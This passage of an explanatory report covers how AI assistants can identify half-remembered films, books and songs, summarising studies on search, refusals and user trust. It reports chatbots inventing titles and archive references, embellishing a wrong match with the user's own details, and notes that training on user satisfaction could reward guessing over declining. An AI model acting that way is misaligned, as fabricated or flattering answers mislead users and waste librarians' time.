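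The comparison starts with a list of everything the person said about the item. The assistant then marks each detail as confirmed, contradicted or unknown, using an account of the work that it obtained without mentioning those details. Suppose all it has on *Jake Speed* is a one-sentence plot summary, the year (1986) and the name of the star (Wayne Crawford). For the request about the kidnapped girl, the result would be:

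| Detail in the request | Mark |
|---|---|
| Someone kidnaps a girl | Confirmed |
| The hero of adventure paperbacks is real | Confirmed |
| His partner writes the books | Confirmed |
| The girl's sister joins the search | Confirmed |
| Her grandfather writes to the heroes | Unknown |
| The film is from the 1990s | Contradicted |
| Bill Pullman plays the hero | Contradicted |

Some details rule out far more films than others, so it would be a mistake just to count how many a candidate matches. In a catalogue of 100,000 films, a detail that one film in ten shares, such as a kidnapping, leaves 10,000 candidates. If only one film in 5,000 has a paperback hero who turns out to be real, that detail leaves 20. A candidate that matches only common details is still a weak guess, however many it matches.

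The more reliably people remember a kind of detail, the more a contradiction on it should count against a candidate. Suppose people misremember a film's decade one time in five, and four out of five wrong films come from a decade other than the one they remember. A mismatch is then four times as likely if the film is wrong as if it is right, so it should cut the candidate's odds to a quarter of what they were. A match on one rare plot detail can easily outweigh that. *Jake Speed* remains a strong candidate despite both contradictions.

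An assistant should keep "unknown" separate from "contradicted". The catalogue description of *My First Book* did not mention the pictures that the parent remembered, but it did not contradict them. *PseudoBench* (2026), a test of AI research agents, applies a similar rule to references. It instructs the judging model not to call a reference made up just because it is incomplete, and to lower its confidence when the evidence is inconclusive.

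But details the assistant can't confirm don't support a candidate either. A short summary of *The Pagemaster* would confirm that a boy enters a fantasy world, but not whether the film includes the paintbrush or the peanut butter. Since only the common details match, the assistant should treat the film as a weak guess. The same evidence would also make *My First Book* a weak guess, although it was the right answer. The assistant would need a fuller account of each work to tell which was the better candidate.

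The marks are also more useful than a single verdict. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) criticises commercial reference checkers that return only "real" or "fake" and don't say which part is wrong. *CiteAnchor* (2026) argues that a checker should explain why it flagged a reference and supply the records behind its decision. An assistant could likewise attach the supporting sentence to each "confirmed" mark. If it finds no such sentence, it should change the mark to "unknown".

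This rule would have caught the *Pagemaster* answer only if the supporting sentences came from outside that conversation. A plot summary from a new conversation is safer, but the model still wrote it, and if the model gives the same false scene every time, only an outside source would expose the error.

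## Searching catalogues and the web before answering

An assistant needs an independent account of a work to check its candidate, and a search can supply one. The assistant can turn the request into several short queries, loosen the doubtful details, and search the catalogues most likely to list the item. It can then confirm that each candidate exists and compare its recorded plot or lyrics with the request.

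### From one long request to several short queries

The book requests that Lin and colleagues collected from Goodreads average 156 words, and many of those words describe the reader's life. In *Single-Turn LLM Reformulation Powered Multi-Stage Hybrid Re-Ranking*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) had a small general-purpose language model shorten the 2025 TREC requests before searching. They instructed it to name the type of item, keep concrete details, cut filler such as "I remember seeing", and never add a name that the request didn't support. The short queries improved the recall of the first search by 20.6% and the final ranking of the top ten by 33.9%, compared with the original wording.

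The prompt also told the model to remove most expressions of uncertainty, which is risky. "I thought it was Bill Pullman" becomes "Bill Pullman", and the search then favours Pullman's films. An assistant can avoid this by keeping a separate list of the doubtful details and writing several queries. For the request about the kidnapped girl, they might be:

| Query | Change |
|---|---|
| 1990s comedy film Bill Pullman paperback adventure hero kidnapped girl | None |
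| comedy film Bill Pullman paperback adventure hero kidnapped girl | Drops the decade |
| 1990s comedy film paperback adventure hero kidnapped girl | Drops the actor |
| film pulp novel hero turns out to be real, helps woman rescue sister | Drops both and imitates a plot summary |

The last query is the most likely to find *Jake Speed*. Its wording is based on a finding from Lin's team, reported by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, that the team's system did better when it predicted what a book's record would contain than when it copied phrases from the request.

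With two doubtful details, four queries cover every combination of keeping or dropping them. With five there are 32 combinations, but dropping the details one at a time and then all together takes only seven queries, including the original. The assistant should usually drop names and dates first and rare plot details last. It can often widen a date instead of dropping it. The person who read *Social Crimes* "probably in 2000" would have found it with a range of 1995 to 2005.

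If no work has both of two remembered details, the assistant should search for each one separately. For *Shazaam*, a supposed film starring Sinbad as a genie, a search for 1990s genie films leads to *Kazaam*, and a search for Sinbad's films leads to comedies without a genie. The assistant should prefer the candidate that matches the rarest details and mark any detail it contradicts. If two films each match a different part of the description, the person may have merged them, so the assistant should keep both on the list.

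### What the catalogues contain

A national library's catalogue is an obvious place to look for a book. The Library of Congress's *Year 2023 at a Glance* lists a total of more than 25.77 million catalogued books. However, its collection lacks some American books, according to the library's *Frequently Asked Questions* page.

Self-published books are among the most likely to be missing from the catalogue. Publishers can get a catalogue record before a book comes out, but the library's *CIP Program Membership Requirements* exclude authors who pay to publish their own work. Those authors may be able to get a control number through a second programme, but its *Scope* page excludes books published only in electronic form, mass market paperbacks and anything "not intended for wide distribution to libraries". Even a control number does not guarantee a catalogue record. The library can still acquire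 an excluded book as a gift, a purchase or a copyright deposit, so the book may still have a record.

Library records also seldom describe a plot in detail, so failing to find a remembered scene in them is very weak evidence that the book doesn't exist.

The film database IMDb has the same weakness, though its size makes this easy to miss. IMDb (2024) listed 19.0 million titles, of which 86% were television or podcast episodes and only 676,123 were films. It had 2.8 million short plot outlines but 77,447 full synopses. Even if every synopsis belonged to a different film, only 11% of films would have one. A search of IMDb for a magic paintbrush or a peanut butter scene would therefore miss most films that contain one. Looking up the title of a feature film is a much better test, and an empty result is a good reason to doubt the title. The database has since grown to almost 26 million titles,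 according to Santoro's New Year 2026 post on IMDb's community forum.

As catalogues grow, they don't cover every kind of work equally well. An undated Tubefilter article quotes IMDb's requirement that an entry "must be of general public interest". An experienced forum member replying to thomas_ely_sage (2024) in *Commercial, not short film* wrote that IMDb had accepted advertisements "for a few years now", so many older ones are probably missing. Local television programmes and deleted online videos are probably covered even less well, since a contributor has to remember them, care enough to add them and find evidence for the entry.

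MusicBrainz, a music catalogue maintained by volunteers, lists 38.8 million recordings, according to its *Database statistics* (2026). Streaming services had 253 million tracks at the end of 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Music streaming platforms now host quarter of a BILLION tracks*. These totals don't show what share of streaming tracks MusicBrainz covers, because one recording can appear as several tracks and MusicBrainz also lists recordings that no streaming service offers. Almost half of the streaming tracks had fewer than ten plays in 2025, so few people are likely to ask about them.

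Coverage also seems to vary by country. In January 2026, MusicBrainz listed 85,349 releases for Finland and 89,582 for Spain, which has almost nine times as many people. Finland may release more music per person, but it may also have more volunteers adding releases. MusicBrainz does not store lyrics, so an assistant with only a line of the chorus needs to search a lyrics site first.

### When the search tool does not report a miss

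Many search tools return their best few results even when none is relevant, so a failed search looks like a successful one. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, studied what happens when the tool reports that it found nothing relevant. They used 557 factual questions and an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Each model answered every question twice, once with the full index and once with the passages containing the answer removed.

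With the ordinary search tool, three models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5) declined on average 24% of the questions whose answers were missing. The team then replaced the irrelevant passages the tool returned with a short message that it had found nothing reliable and that the index might not contain the information. The models then declined 84% of the time, and wrong answers fell from 65% to 11%. A bare code for "no result" worked slightly less well (80%), and adding a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown" worked best (93%). A warning above the irrelevant passages barely helped (29%).

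Two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, declined only 3% of the time after the explained message, because they answered from memory. They were right on 39% of the questions and gave a wrong or hedged answer on about 43%, although the automatic scoring probably overstates the errors. Telling them in the system prompt to answer "unknown" without supporting evidence raised refusals to only 17%.

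If a search finds nothing and the model then names a title from memory, such as *Jake Speed*, that title may be the right one. But the search hasn't confirmed it, so the assistant should look it up by name before offering it.

A developer who adds such a message also has to detect misses, which is harder. In the main experiment, the researchers already knew which answers were missing. When they had a language model judge the results strictly, the tool reported a miss on 61% to 71% of the questions without an answer in the index, but also on 28% to 36% of those with one. With film requests, a judge this strict would often reject the right film because the description contains errors.

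### What extra searching does to unanswerable questions

If an item is absent, more searching may give the model more material for a wrong answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* with 1,188 questions, half of them answerable. The other half asked about unknown facts, rested on a false premise or left out necessary information. The team tried to match each unanswerable question with an answerable one of similar length and subject, so that models couldn't easily tell them apart by style. Nine models answered first without searching, then with up to ten searches of Wikipedia.

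| Type of question | Right answers, no search | Right answers, search | Correctly declined, no search | Correctly declined, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown facts | 40.7% | 60.2% | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| False premise | 50.8% | 65.3% | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| Missing information | 73.8% | 80.6% | 27.7% | 22.0% |
| All | 55.5% | 68.8% | 54.7% | 47.7% |

Search clearly helped with the answerable questions. It harmed performance on the unanswerable ones less generally than the averages suggest, because much of the harm came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate of correct refusals fell from 61% to 28%. The other eight models dropped by only about 2.5 points on average, and one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly.

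In a separate test that varied the number of searches, OpenAI's o4-mini became much more accurate on answerable questions with the first search and levelled off after about seven, while its correct refusals kept falling up to the limit of 19 searches. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and none of the questions was about a half-remembered film. But a request for a film that doesn't exist combines a false premise with missing information, the two kinds of question on which search did the most harm.

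The content of the search results seems to matter more than how often the model searches. Six models declined to answer 89% to 99% of the time when every relevant page that Xie and colleagues retrieved suggested the question was unanswerable, but only 16% to 20% of the time when every such page seemed to support an answer. Some of this difference may come from the questions themselves, since a well-known false premise is easier to spot and also attracts more pages that debunk it.

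Few half-remembered items have a page debunking them. Snopes has debunked *Shazaam*, but nobody publishes an article saying that no film contains a particular carriage accident. An assistant searching for that film will find plenty of films with carriages and no result showing that it should stop searching.

Telling models that they may decline raised correct refusals from 50% to 60% across six models and reduced right answers by only 1.5 points. Adding examples of good refusals to the prompt raised correct refusals to 63% but reduced right answers slightly more.

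### When to stop searching

Models can recognise that a search is failing and still carry on. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave search agents (models that choose their own searches) factual questions, a small collection of paragraphs to search and eight actions each. In one condition, the researchers secretly replaced every search result with an unrelated paragraph. The models judged these results useless 97% to 100% of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven models stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on one question out of 284. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 right.

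Instructions did little to fix this. Writing the stopping rule into the prompt worked only partly, and when the smaller models were told how many actions they had, they waited until the last one. Doubling the limit to 16 led these models to make about twice as many searches without getting more answers right. A better fix was for the software around the model to end the search once the model had judged five results in a row useless. This improved every model's success rate with the failing source.

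Five won't suit every case, because Zhang and colleagues chose it for a test in which any source that recovered did so after at most three failures. In a longer outage, the rule could stop the search just before the source recovers. Every question in the test also had an answer, so a model that stopped and guessed might well be right. A half-remembered film may not exist, so when the assistant stops searching, it should assess its best candidate and possibly decline to give an answer.

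Counting failed searches also doesn't show whether the searches were different. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (Soudani, Lingg and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule based mainly on whether a search is still finding new documents. If it is, the agent continues. If it has stopped finding them and the queries have become repetitive while parts of the question remain open, the agent gets a prompt to change direction. It stops only when the search seems exhausted.

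An assistant could reasonably stop searching once it has tried leaving each doubtful detail out of the query, searched at least one catalogue that should list this kind of item, and found no new plausible titles in its last few searches. Developers should decide how many searches count as "a few" by testing the assistant on requests with known answers.

### When to ask the person instead

The assistant should run the obvious searches before asking a clarifying question, unless the request is too vague to search, because answering a question takes the person some effort and another search usually takes a few seconds. However, models seem to ask too rarely. In the over-searching study, models with search declined 22% of the questions with missing information, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state. Replies that only asked for clarification counted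 as declining.

Suppose the searches have left 20 equally likely films. If ten are animated, asking whether the film was animated cuts the list to ten. Asking about a detail that only one of them has would leave one film 5% of the time and 19 films otherwise, or about 18 on average. If there is a 60% chance that the person remembers whether the film was animated, that question still leaves 14 films on average, which is better than another search that returns the same 20.

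If the searches have found no candidates, the best question is usually one whose answer changes where to look. Asked "Where did you see it?", the user might name a cinema, a school or a local television station. If it was a local station, an empty result from IMDb is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Open questions are safer than suggestions such as "Was there a genie?", because people can come to remember details that someone has suggested to them.

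### Confirming a candidate when the web repeats inventions

The assistant should look up each serious candidate by title, creator and year together, because an invented title is often paired with a real author. It should then find a plot summary or the published lyrics and compare them with the request detail by detail.

A web page mentioning a title is weaker evidence that the work exists than it used to be. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* published a summer reading list of 15 books, only five of them real, according to the blog post *The fake summer reading list* (2025). The invented books included *Tidewater Dreams*, attributed to the real novelist Isabel Allende. A freelancer had used AI to write the list and not checked it. 404 Media's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI Hallucinated Books* reports that library users then asked for the invented titles. A web search for *Tidewater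 Dreams* can now find both the list and articles about the mistake, so the number of results doesn't show whether the book exists. A list of Allende's books from her publisher would show whether she wrote it.

Invented books also reach the web in less noticeable ways. A newsletter by White discusses a book that ChatGPT made up and attributed to Matt Colquhoun. In the forum thread *Does this book exist?*, a reader posted ChatGPT's description of a science fiction novel and asked whether it was real. Someone replied that A.G. Riddle's *The Lost Colony* does exist. If ChatGPT invented the plot, the thread now connects a false description to a real title. An assistant that later searches for a scene from that description could find the thread and take it as evidence that the scene is in Riddle's book.

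According to one forum comment, a blogger quoted a chatbot's description of a book that did not exist, and the chatbot later found the post and repeated the description word for word. The comment doesn't identify the blogger or the book, so this is only an anecdote. Boucher's test with *Suckered* is better evidence that this can happen.

An assistant should count independent sources rather than pages, so ten articles that repeat one reading list count as one source. It should also check when each page was published. A librarian told 404 Media that people had been asking for AI-invented books since the release of GPT-3.5 in late 2022, so a review from 2005 is unlikely to describe one, though it could still describe a human hoax.

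Dates are useful for checking real books too. Maiberg (2024), in *Google Books Is Indexing AI-Generated Garbage*, searched Google Books for a stock phrase from ChatGPT's answers and found dozens of books. Most of those on the first eight pages of results appeared to be AI-generated. Such books exist, so they would pass a check of title and author, but one first published in 2024 can't be the book someone read at school in 1995.

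Some real items will fail these checks. The only surviving trace of a local advertisement may be a forum post by someone else who remembers it. The assistant can mention the post, but it should say that it found no record of the advertisement itself and that the post is only another person's memory.

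## How people respond to wrong matches and to "I could not find it"

No published study seems to have measured how people looking for a half-remembered item respond when an assistant offers a candidate or says it found no match, and the nearest work measures other things. He, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Tip of the Tongue Query Elicitation for Simulated Evaluation*, had people write tip-of-the-tongue requests, but only to test search systems. *Exploring the Zero-Shot Known-Item Retrieval Capabilities of LLMs* (2025) compared how often four models answered requests for books, games and films correctly and how often they made up an answer. NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes a comparison between a language model and forum users on 150 requests each for books, games and films. It examines which requests get solved, not what the people who posted them thought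 of the replies.

Four studies from 2026 measured how people respond to wrong answers and refusals, though in other settings. They suggest that people dislike receiving a refusal and easily accept false answers. However, someone looking for a film they have seen may recognise the right answer, which the people in these studies mostly could not do.

### Satisfaction with false answers and refusals

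Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, such as what happens if you swallow gum. Each question came with a prepared reply, which was true, false, or a refusal ("I am unable to answer that question"). People in one group saw no refusals, people in two groups saw two refusals each, and people in another two groups saw four each. One of the two-refusal groups and one of the four-refusal groups also got a short reason, either that the AI had found too little information or that the information conflicted. The table shows how satisfied people were, on a scale from 1 to 5.

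| Group | True answers | False answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two refusals, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four refusals, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

People were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers less accurate than true ones (about 3.1 versus 3.9). Giving a reason made two refusals more acceptable, but with four refusals the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

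If these ratings were used to score answers, with a refusal that gives a reason set at 0 and a true answer at 1, a false answer in the same group would score 0.58. The penalty for a wrong title, λ, would then be negative. An assistant that maximized this score would name a title every time, even with no chance of being right. Training a model on users' ratings could also push it toward guessing.

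Satisfaction is a poor measure of harm, though. Participants rated each reply just after reading it, before they could act on it or find out that it was false. They rated the accuracy of false answers near the middle of the scale, so they may have had doubts but probably didn't know the answers were false. The wording also disadvantaged refusals, because the question was "How satisfied are you with the AI's answer?" and a refusal doesn't contain an answer.

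People viewed refusals much more favorably when Nahar and colleagues asked them about AI in general at the end. On average, they rated their agreement that refusing is more ethical than risking false information at 4.12 out of 5, but their agreement that some answer is better than none at only 3.03. Refusals had no clear effect on how people rated the system as a whole, except among those who strongly dislike uncertainty, who rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the others.

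People did not rate a system's answers as more accurate when it sometimes refused, and Nahar and colleagues conclude that users don't automatically recognise caution as discernment. That conclusion should be more tentative, because the refusals replaced equal numbers of true and false answers. People saw nine true and nine false answers with no refusals, eight of each with two refusals and seven of each with four. Half of the answers were false in every group, so participants were right not to rate the refusing systems' answers as more accurate. An assistant that declines mostly when it would have been wrong might earn more trust, but this experiment could not show that.

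The team also left out obscure topics and trivia, which include most half-remembered films. People expect an assistant to know what happens if you swallow gum, but someone who has spent ten years looking for a film may be less surprised, and less annoyed, when the assistant can't find it either.

On the other hand, a cautious assistant may decline far more often than the systems in this study, which refused at most 22% of the time. Assistant B, the cautious one in the scoring example, would decline about 40% of requests even if only 5 in 100 were for absent items. Most people probably ask for this kind of help too rarely to notice how often it declines. But someone working through a list of forgotten childhood books would notice quickly, and a short explanation might not help much by the fourth refusal.

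### Wrong answers about films

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. The questions were about six small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also get advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it almost always gets these details wrong.

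The first experiment used the live model. The others used wrong answers it had given earlier, and in the last experiment participants saw the advice without asking for it. In three of the experiments, half the participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. The table shows how often people declined to answer.

| Experiment | No AI | With AI | No AI, paid for accuracy | With AI, paid for accuracy |
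|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310) | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 (812) | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 (843) | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (853) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

People who were not paid for accuracy got 27.5% of the answers right on their own and 9.2% with AI advice, but they were much more confident with the advice. In the one experiment that measured confidence, theirs averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it, compared with 37.7 and 73.5 among people paid for accuracy. Payment led people to ask for advice slightly less often and to get more answers right when they had AI, but they still rarely declined.

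Participants who had got good answers from chatbots before had some reason to trust this one, because they didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model fails on. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that, because the advice was usually wrong, people could not have been sensibly relying on a good tool. But the advice did harm whether or not people's trust was reasonable. People with AI advice answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some right answers with wrong ones, as well as prompting answers to questions people would otherwise have skipped.

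Nahar and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2025 study by Kaate and colleagues, in which people asked an AI-generated persona questions. The persona made up an answer to 52% of the questions that had no answer, and people accepted the made-up answer in more than half of those cases.

The film experiments used only one kind of question and a model that was almost always wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried three newer models (GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash), which often got the other details right but all failed on the hardest one, the vehicle that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. A more accurate model would mislead people less often, but it is not known whether people would trust its remaining errors more.

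A more important difference is that participants may never have seen the films, or may not have noticed the details. Someone looking for *The Peanut Butter Solution* remembers the peanut butter and can object when a film lacks it. The findings therefore probably apply best to details the person remembers weakly or not at all. If an assistant embellishes a match with such details, the person may take the false description as confirmation and become more confident in the wrong title.

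### What people do after a refusal

A refusal may also change how people treat the next answer. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Participants made a choice, saw the AI's advice and could then change their mind. One group got advice every time. The researchers told the other group that the AI would give advice only when it judged that advice would help, and for two decisions it displayed "No advice available." Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

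They analysed results for 455 people, after excluding those who failed checks for attention, understanding or automated responses. The effect depended on how good people thought they were with money:

| Self-rated skill | Accepted advice, AI always advised | Accepted advice, AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

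The drop in the second row could be due to chance. The difference between the two rows is better supported, although the first row is based on only 115 people.

Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that people who consider themselves experts get tired of weighing advice against their own judgement, and that an occasional refusal from the AI gives them a rest. These people did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes declined (2.14 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). But the researchers estimate that the reduced effort accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the roughly 15-point difference in acceptance, so most of the effect is unexplained.

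A person with a half-remembered film doesn't clearly belong in any one row. They know what they remember better than the assistant does, but may know much less about which films exist. They also usually make one request, not eight. The idea about effort may still apply, because each candidate is something for the person to check. If an assistant lists ten weak candidates, the person has ten films to compare with their memory and may stop looking carefully before reaching the right one.

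In this experiment, as in the one by Nahar and colleagues, users could not infer anything from a refusal about the quality of the other answers. The researchers chose at random which advice to withhold, and all the advice they gave was sound. A real assistant should decline when its candidate matches are weak, and users may learn to notice this.

*Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) is the best source on how people react in ordinary use. AVA is an assistant that answers questions from a library of more than 4,000 World Bank reports. If the reports don't support an answer, it replies "I don't know", gives a brief reason and suggests ways to rephrase the question. More than 2,200 people used it over five months, and the researchers interviewed 20 of them.

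Most of those interviewed liked the refusals. One said "I don't know" was "half of the answer to what I am looking for", and another valued its honesty. A third rephrased questions until AVA produced a result. But one participant said that if AVA kept replying that way, "I'm just going to go and use Google." Another found "I don't know" rude and wanted AVA to ask "do you mean?" instead. A participant who had searched for one region and got information about another wanted AVA to ask for a year, a mineral or a government agency to help narrow the question.

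Twenty interviews can show the range of reactions but not how common each one is. Four of the six authors work at the World Bank, which hosts AVA. The users were professionals who might put a false figure into a policy document, so they had more reason to value caution than someone trying to name a film.

A refusal from AVA is also easier to interpret than one from a general assistant, because users know which library AVA has searched. Even so, the participant who called a refusal half an answer took it as a sign of a gap in research. A refusal doesn't establish that, since other organisations may have published on the topic.

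Someone who goes to Google after an assistant fails to find a half-remembered film may still find it there. Google may cover something the assistant's sources missed, and the person still has their original description. They are worse off if the assistant gives them an invented title, because they may then search for that title instead of using their description.

### Recognising the right item

Tip-of-the-tongue forums rely on people recognising what they could not name. Arguello and colleagues diagram the process as a question, then potential answers, then a confirmation by the person who asked. Fröbe and colleagues used such confirmations to count solved questions. An assistant can do the same check by offering a candidate and letting the person see whether they recognise it.

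How much the check helps depends on how often people accept a wrong item. Let c be the chance that the candidate is right, a the chance that the person accepts a right candidate, and b the chance that the person accepts a wrong one. If the person accepts, the chance that the candidate is right is

ca / (ca + (1 − c)b)

The table shows the results for two hypothetical people who each accept 95% of right candidates. One is fairly careful and accepts 10% of wrong candidates, while the other accepts half of them. These rates are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

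| Chance the candidate is right | After acceptance, b = 10% | After acceptance, b = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 86% | 56% |
| 10% | 51% | 17% |

Even a candidate with a 40% chance of being right is well worth offering to a careful person, who will reject most of the wrong ones. This only works if the assistant describes the candidate accurately. If it embellishes the match with the person's own details, it probably raises b and removes much of the benefit. If the item never existed, c is zero and any acceptance is a mistake.

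Some matches are also quicker to check than others. A few seconds of a song may be enough, and a film usually has a poster or a trailer. Someone who remembers the cover of a picture book needs only a photograph of it. A novel is harder to check because its cover may have changed between editions and the remembered scene may be hundreds of pages in, so the person might have to borrow the book.

People can reject the right item too. The searcher who seems to have been looking for *Jake Speed* thought it starred Bill Pullman. They might have dismissed the film if shown only a cast list, but a clip of the paperback hero could have helped them recognize it. The assistant should show the part of the item that the person remembers best.

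Suggesting a real but wrong work can even help the search. If the person replies that the film they remember looked similar but was animated, the assistant learns about both its style and its format.

When an assistant invents a title, the person searches for it, finds no poster or plot summary to recognise, and has to decide whether to keep looking. An exact title and author may persuade them that the book must be findable, so they try a different catalogue, then a second-hand bookseller, then a library.

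Gizmodo's *Librarians Are Tired of Being Accused of Hiding Secret Books* quotes someone who went to a bookshop for an old French book on metaphor that ChatGPT had mentioned and found that it didn't exist. If it takes half a minute to reject a real book that is the wrong match and an hour to search for an invented one, one invented title wastes as much time as 120 wrong matches. Developers should therefore set a much higher λ for invented titles than for wrong matches.

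### Whether a wrong match can change the memory

The half-minute estimate holds only if a person who rejects a wrong match still remembers the original item as well as before, which may not be true. Someone who reads the plot of a similar film and watches its trailer could later mix parts of it into their memory of the original. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect, in which misleading information seen after an event changes what people later report about it. If that happens, the person's next description will include details from the wrong film, which will skew further searches towards it.

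Some evidence on films makes this plausible. Murphy and colleagues' study of invented remakes showed that a suggestion can lead people to claim a memory, but not that it can change one they already have.

The experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues are closer, because the advice led some people to get a detail of a real film wrong that they would otherwise have got right. But these people may have changed their answers without their memories changing. Someone might picture a red uniform, read that it was blue, and answer "blue" because they trust the AI more than themselves. The researchers did not ask again later without the advice, so they could not tell whether anyone's memory had changed.

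The believers in *Shazaam* are a possible counterexample. They reject *Kazaam* even though it is a very plausible wrong match, which might mean that a firm memory can withstand a plausible suggestion. But Carl's memory of avoiding *Kazaam* could have formed after somebody proposed that film as the explanation, in which case the suggestion did change what he remembers. His account alone can't show whether that happened.

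Researchers could test this by asking people to describe films they half remember, then showing one group a wrong match described accurately, another group a wrong match with an embellished description, and a third group nothing. A week later, everyone would describe their film again. If the first two groups included more details from the wrong film than the third group did, the wrong matches had changed either what people remembered or what they were willing to report. Asking people where each detail came from would help to distinguish between these explanations.

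Embellished matches are probably the greater risk. An accurate description of *The Pagemaster* conflicts with the memory of a magic paintbrush, which gives the person a reason to think they are different films. The embellished description removed that reason by adding the paintbrush to *The Pagemaster*. It could also strengthen a false memory, because the person would seem to have independent support for a detail the chatbot had only repeated.

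Despite this risk, the assistant should still offer some uncertain candidates, since one of them may be the film the person wants. But the risk is a reason to keep the list short, because the person may borrow details from each wrong film. The assistant should also get the person's full description before it suggests anything, save that description, and keep searching from it. If the person adds a detail only after seeing a candidate that contains it, the assistant should give that detail less weight.

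A warning may also help, as it did in the study by Murphy and colleagues. Saying clearly that a candidate is only a guess might have a similar effect, depending on how the assistant words its reply.

### The cost to librarians and archivists

People who can't find an invented title often ask a librarian, who then has to look for it too. Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian, told 404 Media that such requests became more common in summer 2025, after the AI-written reading list appeared in special editions of the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer*. A printed list can send many more people to libraries for the same invented book than a private chatbot conversation can.

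Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* gives the only figure on the scale of the problem. The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT generates about 15% of the reference questions it receives by email. Only some of those questions contain invented references, and the article doesn't report how many. The estimate also comes from a single library, and the article doesn't explain how staff recognise questions written by ChatGPT.

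Some of these requests are for unique documents, such as letters or official records, rather than published books. Sarah Falls, who runs researcher engagement at the library, told Vergano that it is "much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist". The only copy of a letter may be in a box that nobody has described in detail, so an archivist may have to search longer before giving up.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose archives historians use heavily, warns in its *Important notice* that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even platforms. Vergano gives two examples, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository.

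The notice also states that AI tools "always produce an answer" and cannot indicate that no information exists. This is an exaggeration, since models declined to answer in many of the tests of made-up names. The ICRC lists several reasons why a reference might not turn up, including an incomplete citation, a document held by another institution and an AI invention. It recommends checking the official online catalogue, contacting the archivists, or looking at published scholarship that cites the archive.

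The ICRC also assures readers that a missing reference "does not mean that the ICRC is withholding information", presumably because some people suspect that it does. Gizmodo reports that people often don't believe librarians who tell them a record doesn't exist, and attributes this to Falls. The Vergano article it draws on doesn't quote her saying so, so this is weaker evidence than the headline suggests. Huddersfield Exposed, a local history site that Gizmodo also quotes, describes a milder reaction. It has seen a big increase in people who start their research with a chatbot and then wonder why they can't find anything to support what the chatbot told them.

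Some imaginary references don't come from AI. According to Gizmodo, a professor found in 2017 that at least 400 papers cited a nonexistent article that was essentially placeholder text. So a librarian can't assume that a chatbot invented a missing title. Knowing where the reference came from would help, and the Library of Virginia plans to ask researchers to check their sources and disclose any that came from AI.

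Falls told Vergano that the library will probably also limit the time its staff spend verifying references. Staff often can't tell at the start whether a reference is invented or obscure, so the limit could affect people looking for real documents that take a long time to find.

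## Choosing and wording the reply

After searching and checking its candidates, an assistant can name one title, offer a short list, ask a question, report that it found nothing, or suggest that the item may not exist as described. Each reply requires different evidence.

| Reply | What must be true first |
|---|---|
| "This looks like *X*" | An independent record shows that X exists, an outside account confirms at least one rare detail, and no other candidate fits nearly as well |
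| "It could be *X* or *Y*" | Records show that both exist, each fits part of the description, and the assistant can list the details that don't fit |
| One clarifying question | The person may well know the answer, and it would narrow the list or change where to search |
| "I could not find it" | The assistant has run the searches it mentions, including some without the doubtful details |
| "It may not exist as you remember it" | The assistant has a specific reason for doubt, such as a documented false memory or the lack of records that such a work should have left |

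If a person's description fits *Jake Speed* except for the decade and the star, the assistant can say "This looks like *Jake Speed*", but "This is it" would go too far because only the person can confirm the match.

If an assistant is 30% sure of a title, the choice between a short list and "I could not find it" depends on the other 70%. If most of that probability is on two other real films, the assistant can offer a short list. If most of it is on "none of these", the reply should begin with "I could not find it" and mention the title afterwards as a long shot. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) proposes a test score based on a similar distinction, between a model that leans towards wrong answers and one that leans towards "I don't know".

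### What a guess is worth

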